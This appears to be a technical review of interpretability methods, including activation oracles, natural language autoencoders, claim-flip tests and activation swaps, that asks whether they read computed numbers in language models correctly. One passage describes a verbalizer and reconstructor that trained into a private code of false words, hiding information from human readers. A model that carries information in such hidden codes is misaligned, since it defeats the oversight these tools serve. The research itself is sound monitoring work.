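Li and colleagues ran a more thorough test using invented facts. They fine-tuned Llama to learn the country, favourite food, favourite sport and other details of fictional people. They then prompted it about these people and asked a LatentQA model, which had not learned the facts, to supply the details from Llama's activations. In one set of facts, the details suited the names, so a person with a name typical of a country was assigned that country. In another, they shuffled the details among the people. In a third, both the people and the details were invented.

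The LatentQA model named the right country 72% of the time when the details suited the names, 3% of the time when the details were shuffled, and never in the invented set. On the shuffled set, its answers matched the original details better than the shuffled details the target model had learned, so it was evidently guessing from the names.

The third set, where the score was zero, is a harsh test because its answers were invented words. An oracle might read the activation and still fail to spell a word it had never seen. The shuffled set is the fairer test because its answers are ordinary. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of it, and their oracles for open models got about 14% right, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. The broader training therefore seems to have helped a little.

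In a last experiment, Li and colleagues reversed the roles, so that the interpreter had learned the invented facts about people and the target model had not. A faithful interpreter should have scored zero. The LatentQA model scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the detail, by reporting facts that the target model had never learned.

Numbers suit this kind of test well because every language model can write any number. Researchers could teach a target model that a fictional town has 4,317 inhabitants, then ask the oracle for the figure. The oracle could get it only from the activation.

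Sums are harder to test with, because the oracle can do them itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Using only sums that the target model gets wrong doesn't solve this, because the oracle is a modified copy of the target model and may make the same mistakes. If the target model is about to write 75 for 47 + 38 and the oracle also gives 75, the oracle may have made the error on its own. Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs on which the two models give different answers. For arithmetic, these would be sums like 47 + 38 where the target model writes 75 and the oracle, given the prompt as text, writes 85. If the oracle then switches to 75 when it receives the activations, it probably got that answer from the target model.

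### Two attempts at repair

Bauer and colleagues made four changes to the original training recipe. They measured the effect with AObench, a set of eleven tests in which a score of 0 means no better than chance.

The most effective change was a new set of questions. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, split a piece of the target model's reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This change alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Replacing web text with the target model's own reasoning in the token-prediction task raised the score to 0.274 by itself. The other two changes were supplying activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one and doubling the injection strength. All four changes together raised the score to 0.435.

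The new oracle was also less vague, and a score for avoiding false claims rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. That score averages four tests, only one of which concerns numbers, so the increase doesn't establish that the oracle reads numbers better. The test on numbers gives the oracle an equation's activations and asks which numbers the equation involves. An oracle can do well on operands by recovering the equation's text.

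Bauer and colleagues describe the gains in capability as marginal. The oracles they trained on narrow tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. So if the quantity is chosen in advance, there is little reason to expect an oracle to be more accurate than a probe.

They also recommend asking the oracle the same question ten times and trusting only answers that recur. In the secret-word game, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers kept only answers that at least eight of the ten samples shared, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter. This removes scattered guesses, but it would do little against a consistent error, such as writing 10 for every sum, because all ten samples could give the same wrong answer.

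Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, divided the oracle's job between two models. The first rebuilds the source text from a single activation, taken at the text's last token, without seeing any question. The second answers questions from the rebuilt text alone, so a user can inspect what the first model recovered. To improve the first model, they sampled eight reconstructions of each text and trained it to prefer the better ones. They scored each reconstruction on gist (35%), details (35%), and proper names and numbers (30%).

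On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the score for gist from 0.454 with the best earlier method to 0.625, and the score for details from 0.531 to 0.623. The score for names and numbers hardly changed. The researchers measured this score with F1, which combines the share of the original names and numbers that the model recovers with the share of the ones it writes that are correct. In a smaller experiment with one round of training, F1 went from 0.232 to 0.228. Even when the training rewarded only names and numbers, F1 reached only 0.242.

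Their test on 250 one-sentence medical summaries directly scores a number, the patient's age, which counts as correct if it is within two years of the true age.

| Method | Correct age | Invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 33% | 99% |
| LatentQA | 39% | 90% |
| Rebuilt text, before preference training | 49% | 6% |
| Rebuilt text, after preference training | 27% | 10% |
| Guessing without any text | 20% | 0% |

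The new method nearly eliminates invented names, but mostly by leaving names out. After preference training, it gets only 3% of them right. That training improved the gist but cut accuracy on ages from 49% to 27%, not far above guessing. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to rewards that rarely emphasise such details.

This repair also can't help with a number like 85 when the source text is "47 + 38". The first model learns text inversion, so it reproduces the source text, which doesn't contain the sum. At best, the second model would receive "47 + 38" and do the addition itself.

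### Testing an oracle on numbers

A researcher who wants to know whether an oracle can read computed numbers could proceed as follows.

1. Collect several hundred sums with answers spread evenly from 100 to 999, and record what the target model writes for each. Include some that it gets wrong. Train a probe on the same activations to check that the answers are readable there at all, since an oracle can't be blamed for missing what isn't present.

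2. Ask the oracle for each answer and count exact matches. The spread of answers matters because an oracle with a favourite number will then be right almost never. If all the answers lay between 1 and 20, always replying "10" would succeed about 5% of the time.

3. Find the rank of the true answer. Compute the probability that the oracle gives to the true answer and to 99 other three-digit numbers. All should have the same number of tokens, because longer strings tend to get lower probabilities. By chance, the true answer would come first in 1% of cases, or about 2 sums out of 200. Ten or more out of 200 would happen by luck less than once in 10,000 such tests.

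4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with shuffled activations, so that the oracle receives the activations from a different sum each time. If it is reading them, its replies should follow the activations to the other sum's answer. Shuffling is a cleaner control than removing the activations, because the oracle still receives the kind of input that it had in training.

5. Give the text of each sum to the oracle without activations, and to an ordinary copy of the model. If they do as well as the oracle with activations, its success is no evidence that the target model had computed anything. The informative cases are then the sums where the target model's answer differs from both of theirs.

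The shuffled runs also help to correct for a favourite number. For a candidate answer y and the activations hᵢ from sum i, the corrected score is

score(y, i) = log p(y | hᵢ) − average of log p(y | hₖ) over the other sums k

Suppose the oracle gives "100" a log probability of −1 whatever the activations. It gives "385" a log probability of −6 with the activations from 147 + 238, and −9 on average with the others. The oracle would write "100", because its raw probability is higher. The correction subtracts each answer's average, so "100" scores 0 and "385" scores 3. A score of 3 means that the activations made the right answer about 20 times more probable than usual.

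## Does rebuilding an activation from a description show that the numbers in it are right?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes each activation in words, then rebuilds the activation from that description. Researchers can therefore measure how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, which they can't do with activation oracles. A close match means the description carries a lot of information about the activation. But the description can still contain a wrong number, because changing one digit may barely change the rebuilt activation.

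### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built an autoencoder from two copies of the target model, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of four or five short passages. The reconstructor, which stops at the layer the activation came from, reads only the description. A fitted linear map plus a constant then turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

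The first stage of training, called the warm start, uses examples. Without it, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list what a language model would need to consider to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary.

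Reinforcement learning follows. The verbalizer writes descriptions, the reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each, and a closer rebuild earns the verbalizer a higher reward. A penalty keeps its writing from drifting far from the warm-start style. At each step the reconstructor also adjusts its own weights to bring its estimates closer to the originals. Both models therefore work to reduce the same loss:

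L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

Here h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the description, AR(z) is the vector rebuilt from z, and E is the average over many activations and descriptions. The loss does not compare the claims in z with the source text or with anything the target model has computed.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

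where h̄ is the average activation. This is R² with vectors in place of single numbers. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the rebuilt vectors miss by 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, getting from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

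The two models could reach a high score by using a hidden code that means nothing to a human reader. To test this, Fraser-Taliente's team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so the information lies mostly in what the words mean. This is little evidence that the descriptions are true, because a false description also keeps its meaning when it is reworded or translated.

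### Which claims are most often false

To measure false claims, the researchers ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then extracted every claim that the text could confirm or refute and judged whether each was true. Claims about the theme of the text were true more often than claims about named people or exact quotations. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat during training even as the FVE rose.

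Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two imperfect signs that a claim in a description is true. First, a claim about the last token of a text was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of the preceding tokens. Second, deleting a true claim from a description damaged the rebuilt activation more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be of much use for single claims.

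Repetition may be weaker evidence that a number is right than that a theme is right. Suppose ten neighbouring activations all contain "a number a little under 500", and the verbalizer tends to write this as 492. That number could appear in all ten descriptions and still be wrong. The activation oracle that answered "10" to almost every sum was also consistent.

All of these checks test claims about the input text. They cannot verify claims about the model's own processing, including claims about a number it has computed but not written.

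### Why a wrong digit costs so little

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue on logical grounds, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that successful rebuilding shows that a description contains enough information to recreate an activation, but not that the description is true. The score is based only on comparing vectors, so it doesn't test the description's claims. They contrast this with intervention experiments, which a wrong explanation can fail. Fraser-Taliente's team backed up their case studies with independent methods, so the objection applies mainly to anyone who relies on the score alone.

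In some cases, a missing or wrong digit barely lowers the FVE, as an invented example shows. Suppose the last digit of a number accounts for 0.1% of the variation in the activations, and the FVE is 0.700 when the description gives that digit correctly. If the description omits the digit, the reconstructor can at best use an average value, and the FVE falls to 0.699. If the description gives a wrong digit and the reconstructor relies on it, the squared error from that digit is about twice as large, because the squared difference between two unrelated values averages twice the variance. The FVE is then about 0.698.

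Joint training can further reduce the penalty for a wrong digit. The reconstructor trains on whatever the verbalizer writes, so if last digits are often wrong, it learns to give them little weight. A wrong digit then barely raises the reconstruction error, and training doesn't push the verbalizer to stop writing digits. The warm start may add to the problem, since its summaries were full of specific examples from the texts and the penalty on drifting preserves that style. This may explain why the rate of false claims stayed flat.

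### The claim-flip test

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measures how much the score depends on each claim. The test uses a normalised score:

r̃ = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

The cosine measures how closely the direction of the rebuilt activation ĥ matches that of the original h, after the average activation is subtracted from both. The floor is the average cosine between rebuilt activations and mismatched originals. A score of 0 is therefore chance level, and 1 is perfect.

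The researcher then changes one claim c in the description z to a false alternative, leaves everything else alone, and computes the drop in the score:

Δr̃(c) = r̃(z) − r̃(z₋c)

where z₋c is the description with the changed claim. If the drop exceeds a threshold, such as 0.05, the claim counts as grounded, meaning that the reconstruction depends on it.

In an invented example, a description containing the words "arithmetic problem whose answer is 491" scores 0.840. Changing 491 to 492 lowers the score by only 0.002, to 0.838, so the description scores almost as well with the wrong answer as with the right one. The drop is far below the 0.05 threshold, so the claim about the answer is not grounded. Changing "arithmetic problem" to "nursery rhyme" lowers the score to 0.610, so the claim that the text is an arithmetic problem is grounded.

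Grounding and truth are separate properties, so there are four possible outcomes. In the table, the true answer is 491.

| Number in the description | Changing it lowers the score | Changing it hardly matters |
|---|---|---|
| 491 (true) | The reconstruction depends on the right number | The number may be a lucky guess, or the reconstructor can't use the digit |
| 492 (false) | The wrong number serves as a signal between the two models | The error goes unpunished |

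Dingeto found the case in the lower left cell in all five standard training runs on small models that had learned from made-up stories. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The description put her at a market with a mirror and still scored 0.94, and changing either false word lowered the score by about 0.1. Training had given the verbalizer and the reconstructor a private code in which the false words carried information.

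Switching to a reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's output exposed the code. The grounded share of the coded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. So even if the score drops when someone changes 491 to 492, it would be wise to repeat the test with an independent reconstructor.

### An audit of 1,517 claims

Dingeto also audited a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on text from the web. Its descriptions reached an average normalised score of 0.84. A language model picked out 1,517 specific claims in them and changed each one at a time. The test detected grounding in 4.2% of the claims at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10.

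To see what carried the score, Dingeto altered whole descriptions in other ways.

| Change to the description | Normalised score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Remove function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Remove content words | 0.04 |

Removing the content words destroys both the gist and the details, so this table alone can't show which affects the score more. But together with the claim-flip results, it suggests that the score depends mostly on the gist.

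The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the test misses some grounded claims. In a control, the raw method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the test missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%, but there is no evidence that it does.

Edits that change more than the intended claim produce the opposite error. An earlier editing model changed only the intended claim in 68.4% of cases, compared with 99.3% for the final one. The earlier model's extra changes inflated the share of claims counted as grounded about sevenfold. This step would be easy with numbers, since a program can replace one digit and leave the rest of the text unchanged.

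The released verbalizer was also often wrong. In one experiment, 74.7% of the claims in a randomly chosen description were false, and 68.8% were still false when a judge picked the most truthful of five descriptions.

### Missing from the activation, or misread?

Dingeto trained linear probes on the same activations to find out how often the activation itself lacked the facts. After correction for chance, the probes recovered about 6% of the specific facts and about 18% of the gist. Averaging activations over many positions raised recovery of the gist to about 50%. Dingeto concludes that most of the missing details were absent from the activation.

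Calling the missing facts "absent" is a little too strong, because linear probes can miss information, as they did with the exact values that sinusoidal probes later read from number embeddings. Some of the missing facts were also available at other layers. For 316 false claims, Dingeto checked where the model's own output step ranked the true value, which was always a single token. It was in the top 50 in 0.6% of cases at the layer the autoencoder reads and in 10.1% at layer 27, close to the end. Reading a later layer would help with some details, but neither the probes nor the output step recovered most of them at any layer tested.

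In the toy stories, by contrast, a probe read some facts correctly 55% to 72% of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. For those facts, the verbalizer failed to pass on information that the activation held.

### Finding the right activation is easier than finding the false claim

A description may be specific enough to match to its activation and still not help a reader decide which of two claims is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) calls these two abilities identification and discrimination, and measures both on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

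To identify which conversation a description came from, the reconstructor rebuilt an activation from the description and compared it with the activations from 40 conversations. It picked the right conversation 95.0% of the time, versus 2.5% for guessing.

In the discrimination test, another model rewrote each description to include one, two or four false claims while still reading naturally. One rewrite changed only "trademark" to "copyright". The reconstructor then rebuilt an activation from each version. The one rebuilt from the original description was closer to the true activation in only 56% to 64% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. With a single false claim, the figure was 60.2%, with a 95% interval from 47.1% to 72.8%, so this result is compatible with guessing. The test favors the autoencoder, because a person reading the description can't compare it with the true activation.

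The geometry of the errors helps to explain why discrimination is so hard. Even with the original description, the rebuilt vector points about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing one token moves the rebuilt vector by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. For an exact right angle, the new error θ follows from

cos θ = cos 22° × cos 1.6°

which gives 22.06 degrees. That is an increase of only 0.06 degrees, and Denamganaï measured the same average increase for rivals with one false claim. Using the description of another conversation increased the error by 23.86 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as a false claim did.

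A serious weakness of this comparison is that Denamganaï assumed the verbalizer's original descriptions were true. If an original claim was already false, altering it only replaced one false claim with another, so neither choice was right. Suppose a quarter of the claims were true before they were altered, roughly the share in Dingeto's experiment, and the reconstructor chose at random between two false ones. It would then have to pick the true claims about 91% of the time to reach 60.2% overall. The test may therefore greatly understate how often the reconstructor picks a true claim over a false one. Even so, nobody could spot a false claim from a single description's score if the claim adds only 0.06 degrees to an error of 22 degrees.

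### From specific claims to numbers

None of these studies scored numbers separately. Fraser-Taliente's team sorted claims by how specific they were, and their closest look at arithmetic was a single conversation in which the answer was 491 and a rigged tool returned 492. Dingeto's audit covered specific claims of all kinds, and the toy stories were about people, places and objects. Denamganaï's rival descriptions were made by changing words. The direct evidence is therefore about specific details in general, and we can only infer that wrong digits affect the reconstruction as little as other wrong details do.

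The inference is fairly safe for a figure that merely appeared earlier in the text, since the activation at a later token need not hold it. It is less safe for a sum the model is about to write, because the activation can hold information about that sum. Sun and colleagues' probes could read the sum's first digit in late layers.

How the model represents the number also matters. The numbers 491 and 492 are only 0.003 apart on a base-2 logarithmic line but 36 degrees apart on a circle for the last digit. If 491 in the description became 492, the output of a reconstructor that rebuilds only a number's rough size would hardly change, while the output of one that rebuilds the digit circles might change a lot.

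A direct test would not be difficult. A researcher could collect sums whose answers a probe can read from the activation, and keep the descriptions that contain an answer. A program would write ten versions of each description, changing only the last digit of the answer, and the reconstructor would rebuild an activation from each version. If the reconstructor ignores the digit, the version with the correct digit should produce the activation closest to the original about 10% of the time. A much higher rate, confirmed with an independent reconstructor, would show that the score can detect a wrong digit.

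### Repairing the autoencoder

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, changed the verbalizer's inputs and reward. In their baseline autoencoder for Qwen3-8B, the verbalizer received one activation from layer 24. In the improved version, it received activations from layers 8 to 35 at the same token, plus one vector that combined information from earlier tokens. They also added a short phase at the end of training in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded accurate claims and penalised false ones.

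The short phase made the claims substantially more accurate. Its main drawback was that the autoencoder became less likely to report a concept the researchers had injected into the model. In an earlier attempt, they had penalised false claims throughout training, and the verbalizer made fewer of them largely by becoming vague. For example, it wrote of an "academic event" at a "likely university setting". An autoencoder can avoid wrong numbers in the same way, by writing "a three-digit number".

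The reward also can't correct every wrong number. The judge checked claims about the text against the text, and claims about what would come next against sampled continuations. Claims about the model's internal state did not affect the reward. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the reward could therefore correct a wrong final answer if the continuations contained the right one, but not a false claim that the model's intermediate value was 41 instead of 42.

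One of Bazzani and Mossing's tests involved mathematics. Qwen3-8B had to answer 4,913 problems with just a number, and the verbalizer described the activation just before the answer. A judge decided whether any of five descriptions named a plausible method, such as "using Vieta's formula". The success rate rose during the first 100 training steps and then declined, even though the reconstruction reward kept improving. This is the clearest sign that the reward can rise while useful information about a calculation disappears from the descriptions. But the judge did not check the numbers, so the test can't show whether a verbalizer reads a number such as 491 correctly.

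Much of a good score can also come from text inversion, in which the description reproduces the source text. One variant, which received 12 neighbouring activations, wrote descriptions that copied runs of 11.2 tokens from the source text on average, compared with 2.8 for the baseline. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full variant.

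Describing every token of a long conversation also takes too much compute. Averaging the activations over a stretch of text reduces the number of descriptions needed, but it dilutes whatever is present at only one token. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, the verbalizer became steadily worse at finding a secret word as the stretch grew longer. The result of a calculation would probably also become harder to find if it appears at only one token.

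### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims, but it learned to restructure its sentences without grounding more of them. The alternative, called RECAP, changes the target model. During training, small linear functions read the activations at one layer and try to predict content that the researchers have chosen. The target model trains on the combined loss

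L_total = L_LM + w · L_content

where L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting text, L_content is the error of the small functions, and w sets how much that error counts. The model thus learns to keep the chosen content in a form that a linear probe can read. To avoid flattering the method, Dingeto measured the results with new probes that had played no part in training.

With RECAP, new verbalizers gave the chosen facts in the toy stories correctly nearly every time, and the private codes disappeared. The results were more modest for Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, where the chosen content was a set of common words that might have appeared in the preceding text.

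| Measure on Pythia-160M (64 chosen words) | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| New probe ranks a present word above an absent one | 77% to 80% | 97% to 99% |
| Words in the description that were really in the text | 6% | 44% |

More than half of the words in the descriptions were still false, although a probe could read the same content well. Neither larger reconstructors nor direct rewards for truth made the descriptions as accurate as the probe. The probe can also be used to check the verbalizer's claims. Given a true claim and a false one, it ranked the true one higher 96% of the time with RECAP and 82% without.

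Such a check matters most when someone wants the description to mislead. Dingeto replaced true words in the descriptions with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. On the RECAP model, a random false word lowered the score by 0.173, but the best-chosen one lowered it by only 0.022. The probe still distinguished these chosen false words from true ones 95% of the time with RECAP, but only 51% without it.

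RECAP can make a model worse at predicting text. With 64 chosen words, the loss rose by 0.010 nats, so the probability of the correct next token fell by about 1% on average, a change too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, equivalent to a fall of 13% to 18%. Most of the gain in readability disappeared after 250 steps of further training without the extra functions, though using them at every tenth step preserved much of it.

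Developers could apply the same method to a number such as a running total, but they would have to choose that number in advance and supply its true value during training. They would then lose the main advantage of an autoencoder, which is that its descriptions can include things nobody thought to ask about. RECAP also brought no benefit for words outside the chosen set. And making a number readable doesn't make the model use it. When Dingeto overwrote the activations that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour barely changed.

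## How can one tell whether the model uses the number that was read?

A reading can be correct even if the number has no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, researchers change the number inside the model and check whether the answer changes to match.

### Three ways to change a number

Suppose a lens gives 21 while a model works on (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. If the model goes on to double that 21, replacing it with 30 in the model's internal state should change the answer from 49 to 67.

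Activation patching is the bluntest method. The researcher runs the model on (13 + 17) × 2 + 7, stores the activation at the same layer and position, and copies it into the original run. This works even if nobody knows how the activation encodes the number. But it also copies everything else in the activation that differs between the two runs, such as information about the operand 13.

Vector addition is more selective. The researcher adds a direction d to the activation h with some strength α:

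h′ = h + αd

The direction can come from the weights of a probe or from a difference of averages, d = μ₃₀ − μ₂₁, where μ₃₀ is the average activation over many prompts in which the intermediate result is 30, and μ₂₁ is the same for 21. Averaging cancels most of what is unrelated to the number.

The third method is the coordinate swap, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses with the J-lens. It exchanges the amounts of two lens directions in the activation:

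h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h

V is a matrix whose two columns are the lens directions for the two numbers. Applying its pseudoinverse, V⁺, to the activation gives two coordinates, c, which measure how much of each direction the activation contains. The operation σ swaps these coordinates.

An invented activation with only two entries shows the steps. Let the direction for 21 be (1, 0), the direction for 30 be (0.6, 0.8), and the activation be h = (3.6, 0.8).

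1. Find the coordinates. Since (3.6, 0.8) = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8), c is (3, 1), and the activation contains mostly 21.
2. Exchange them, which gives σ(c) = (1, 3). The change is (−2, 2).
3. Turn the change back into an activation: −2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, 1.6).
4. Add it to h, which gives h′ = (2.8, 2.4), now mostly 30.

The pseudoinverse is necessary because the two directions overlap. Multiplying h by the direction for 21 would give 3.6 instead of 3, because part of the 30 would count towards the 21. In a real activation with thousands of entries, the swap leaves everything outside these two directions unchanged.

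The formula implies that a swap can change only the part of a number's representation that the lens directions pick up. If the coordinates were (0.1, 0) instead of (3, 1), the swap would move the activation by only (−0.04, 0.08). If the model represents 21 in some other form, the swap therefore barely changes that representation.

### Which answers confirm a reading

The best evidence is an exact answer that the researcher predicted in advance and that would be hard to get any other way. The possible outcomes of changing 21 to 30 are as follows.

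| Answer after the change | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 67 | The model used the number, in this form and at this place |
| 30 | The change pushed a number straight to the output, and the model did no further calculation with it |
| Some other number, or nonsense | The change damaged the activation, or altered more than the number |
| 49 | The model didn't use the number here, or the change missed the copy that it uses |

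The result in the last row comes closest to showing that the model does not use the number, but an unchanged answer is not enough on its own. The researcher also needs to show that the change was strong enough, for example because it redirects the answer in another task, and that it covered every layer and position where a second copy of the number might be stored. A random change of the same size should also not produce 67.

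The interventions of Zhu and colleagues are weak evidence that the model uses the number that was read, because any larger answer counted as a success. Levy and Geva required the exact number, and their interventions produced it in 10% to 15% of cases.

The J-lens work on the calculation with 21, 42 and 49 gives better evidence about the number itself than overwriting the whole activation would, because its patches changed mainly the number and left most of the activation alone. The researchers added differences between average activations to the activations of Claude Opus 4.5, one layer at a time. Replacing the 21 flipped the answer at a depth of about 71 on their scale from 0 to 100, but had no effect in earlier or later layers. Replacing the 42 worked at about 79, and replacing the 49 worked only in the last few layers. These results also show that a test could easily fail if it used the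 wrong layer.

Coordinate swaps on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave more specific results. Swapping 42 for 63 changed the top answer to 70, which is 63 + 7. Swapping 21 for 63 changed it to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Merely pushing 63 towards the output could not explain both results. The lens also showed the word "doubled", and swapping it for "tripled" gave 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

Swapping the operands 4 and 17, by contrast, had almost no effect, although 17 was readable in the lens. The model must have used 17 to get 21, so it apparently used a copy that the lens directions don't capture. The researchers conclude that the first addition takes place outside the J-space. An unchanged answer therefore suggests that the model doesn't use the copy that was swapped, but isn't enough to show that it doesn't use the number at all.

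### How Claude counts the characters in a line

The same problem is clearest in line breaking, which models do constantly without being asked. Old emails, source code and scanned articles often have a fixed maximum line width. To continue such a text, a model has to start a new line when the next word won't fit. The input doesn't state how long each line is, and tokens differ in length, so the model has to count characters.

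Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put in new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

A linear probe after layer 1 could read the current character count with an R² of 0.985. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, that would mean a typical error of about 5 characters, and fewer than one reading in ten would round to the exact count. A second set of probes, one for each possible count, also had a typical error of 5, so the count at this stage is approximate.

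The counts lie along a curve, although the high R² suggests a straight line ordered by size. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each of the 150 counts. Six directions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, and within them the counts formed a twisting curve, somewhat like a helix, with neighbouring counts close together. The researchers call such a curve a manifold.

A curve can keep 150 counts distinguishable within a small space by bending back and forth, whereas a straight line would need very large values at one end. The model can also compare two counts by rotating one curve against the other. Some attention heads, the parallel units within an attention component, do this with the current count and the line width, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads then attend to the previous line break just as the current line is about to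 run out.

One such head would not distinguish some distances, for example 5 characters remaining from 17, so the model combines several heads that respond at different distances from the end. It then compares the space remaining with the length of the word it is about to write.

Three kinds of test support this account:

- **Removing the curve.** The researchers set the activation's component in the count directions to zero at one early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Removing random directions served as the baseline.
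- **Changing the count.** In one prompt the line had reached 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum.", needed ten more. The researchers replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count, using the same arithmetic as above, at three early layers and the last two tokens. Changing only the six count directions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.
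- **Misleading the heads from outside.** Some of the counting heads also respond to "@@", a marker in files that list changes to computer code. Inserting it into ordinary text drew their attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction. Of 180 two-character strings that the researchers tried, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that did serious damage were mostly code symbols.

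The third test is valuable because it changes only the input, so its result can't be due to an unnatural activation. The match was imperfect, though, because other strings also somewhat lowered the probability of a line break.

The researchers might easily have missed the curve. They made little progress at first with patches and straight-line probes, which they sometimes fitted to quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the position and the line width. They found the right quantities only after automatically breaking the activations down into a large dictionary of recurring directions.

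A later project on models with public weights, *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, also found directions that respond most strongly at particular positions in a line. But automatically written descriptions of these directions often left out their role in counting, so a tool that finds the right part of an activation may still label it wrongly.

### An empty lens and a working count

The J-lens researchers returned to this task with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it short passages with fixed line widths and varied only the instruction, which was to continue the text, report the number of characters in a line, or give the first letter of that number. In each case they looked for two-digit numbers and number words in the lens. They then swapped the lens coordinates of every number from 40 to 49 for those of the corresponding number from 60 to 69, at every position. The table gives the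 results for one passage.

| Task | Numbers in the lens | Behaviour before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Breaks the line at about the right width | Unchanged |
| Report the count | At 20 positions | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of the count | At more than 20 positions | "F" | "S" |

The pattern was the same in eleven passages. The model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. Its answers to the two questions reliably changed to match the swapped numbers, but its line breaks didn't.

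The first row shows that a model can hold a number even when the reading is blank. The model couldn't have broken the lines at about the right width without some record of how long they were, but the lens showed no number. Someone who relied on the lens would have concluded that the model wasn't counting.

The unchanged line break after the swap shows only that the count isn't in the lens directions, which the blank reading had already suggested. If the coordinates of the forties and the sixties are both close to zero, exchanging them changes almost nothing, as in the example with (0.1, 0). The better evidence that a count drives line breaks comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who changed the count directions themselves in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It is plausible that Sonnet 4.5 breaks lines with a similar curve, but this hasn't been established.

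The successful swaps are also inexact. The swap maps 46 to 66, but the model answered 65. The model may have had only an approximate count, or the swap may have transferred "sixty-something" more accurately than the last digit. The first-letter task is even less precise, because every number from 60 to 79 begins with S when spelled out. These results show that the model used the size of the number in the lens, but not that it used each digit.

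The researchers think the model keeps a count for routine use and copies it into the J-space when a task requires it to report the number or do something unusual with it. That would explain why more numbers appeared in the first-letter task than in the others, since the model had to hold the count for a further step without writing it.

A model can also use the information in a reading for some tasks but not others. In a similar experiment with Spanish passages, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. But when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Researchers therefore have to run the intervention on the task they are studying.

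### Why swapping number words fails

In another experiment, the researchers tested whether the same swap could change the answers to different questions. For example, swapping France for China should make the model give China's capital, language and continent when asked about France. They used countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and 12 swaps per question, for a total of 192 trials.

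The swap produced the intended answer in 76 trials. It worked best for countries (42 out of 48) and worst for number words (0 out of 48). Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total from 76 to 101, but double strength pushes the activation well past a simple exchange. In the two-entry example above, it would turn the coordinates (3, 1) into (−1, 5) instead of (1, 3).

Failures were most common when the original concept had appeared only weakly in the lens, and number words appeared the most weakly of the four categories. The researchers offer two explanations. The model may calculate with small whole numbers outside the J-space, as it seems to when it breaks lines. Or the J-space may contain the numbers in a form that doesn't line up with the lens directions for "three" or "seven", which the lens derives from single vocabulary tokens.

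The swaps of 21 and 42 worked on the same model, which complicates both explanations, because some numbers evidently do line up with their lens directions. One difference is that the model had just calculated 21 and 42, whereas the number words were already in the prompt. So were the operands 4 and 17, and swapping them also failed. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that the lens may work better for numbers the model has calculated than for numbers it has read.

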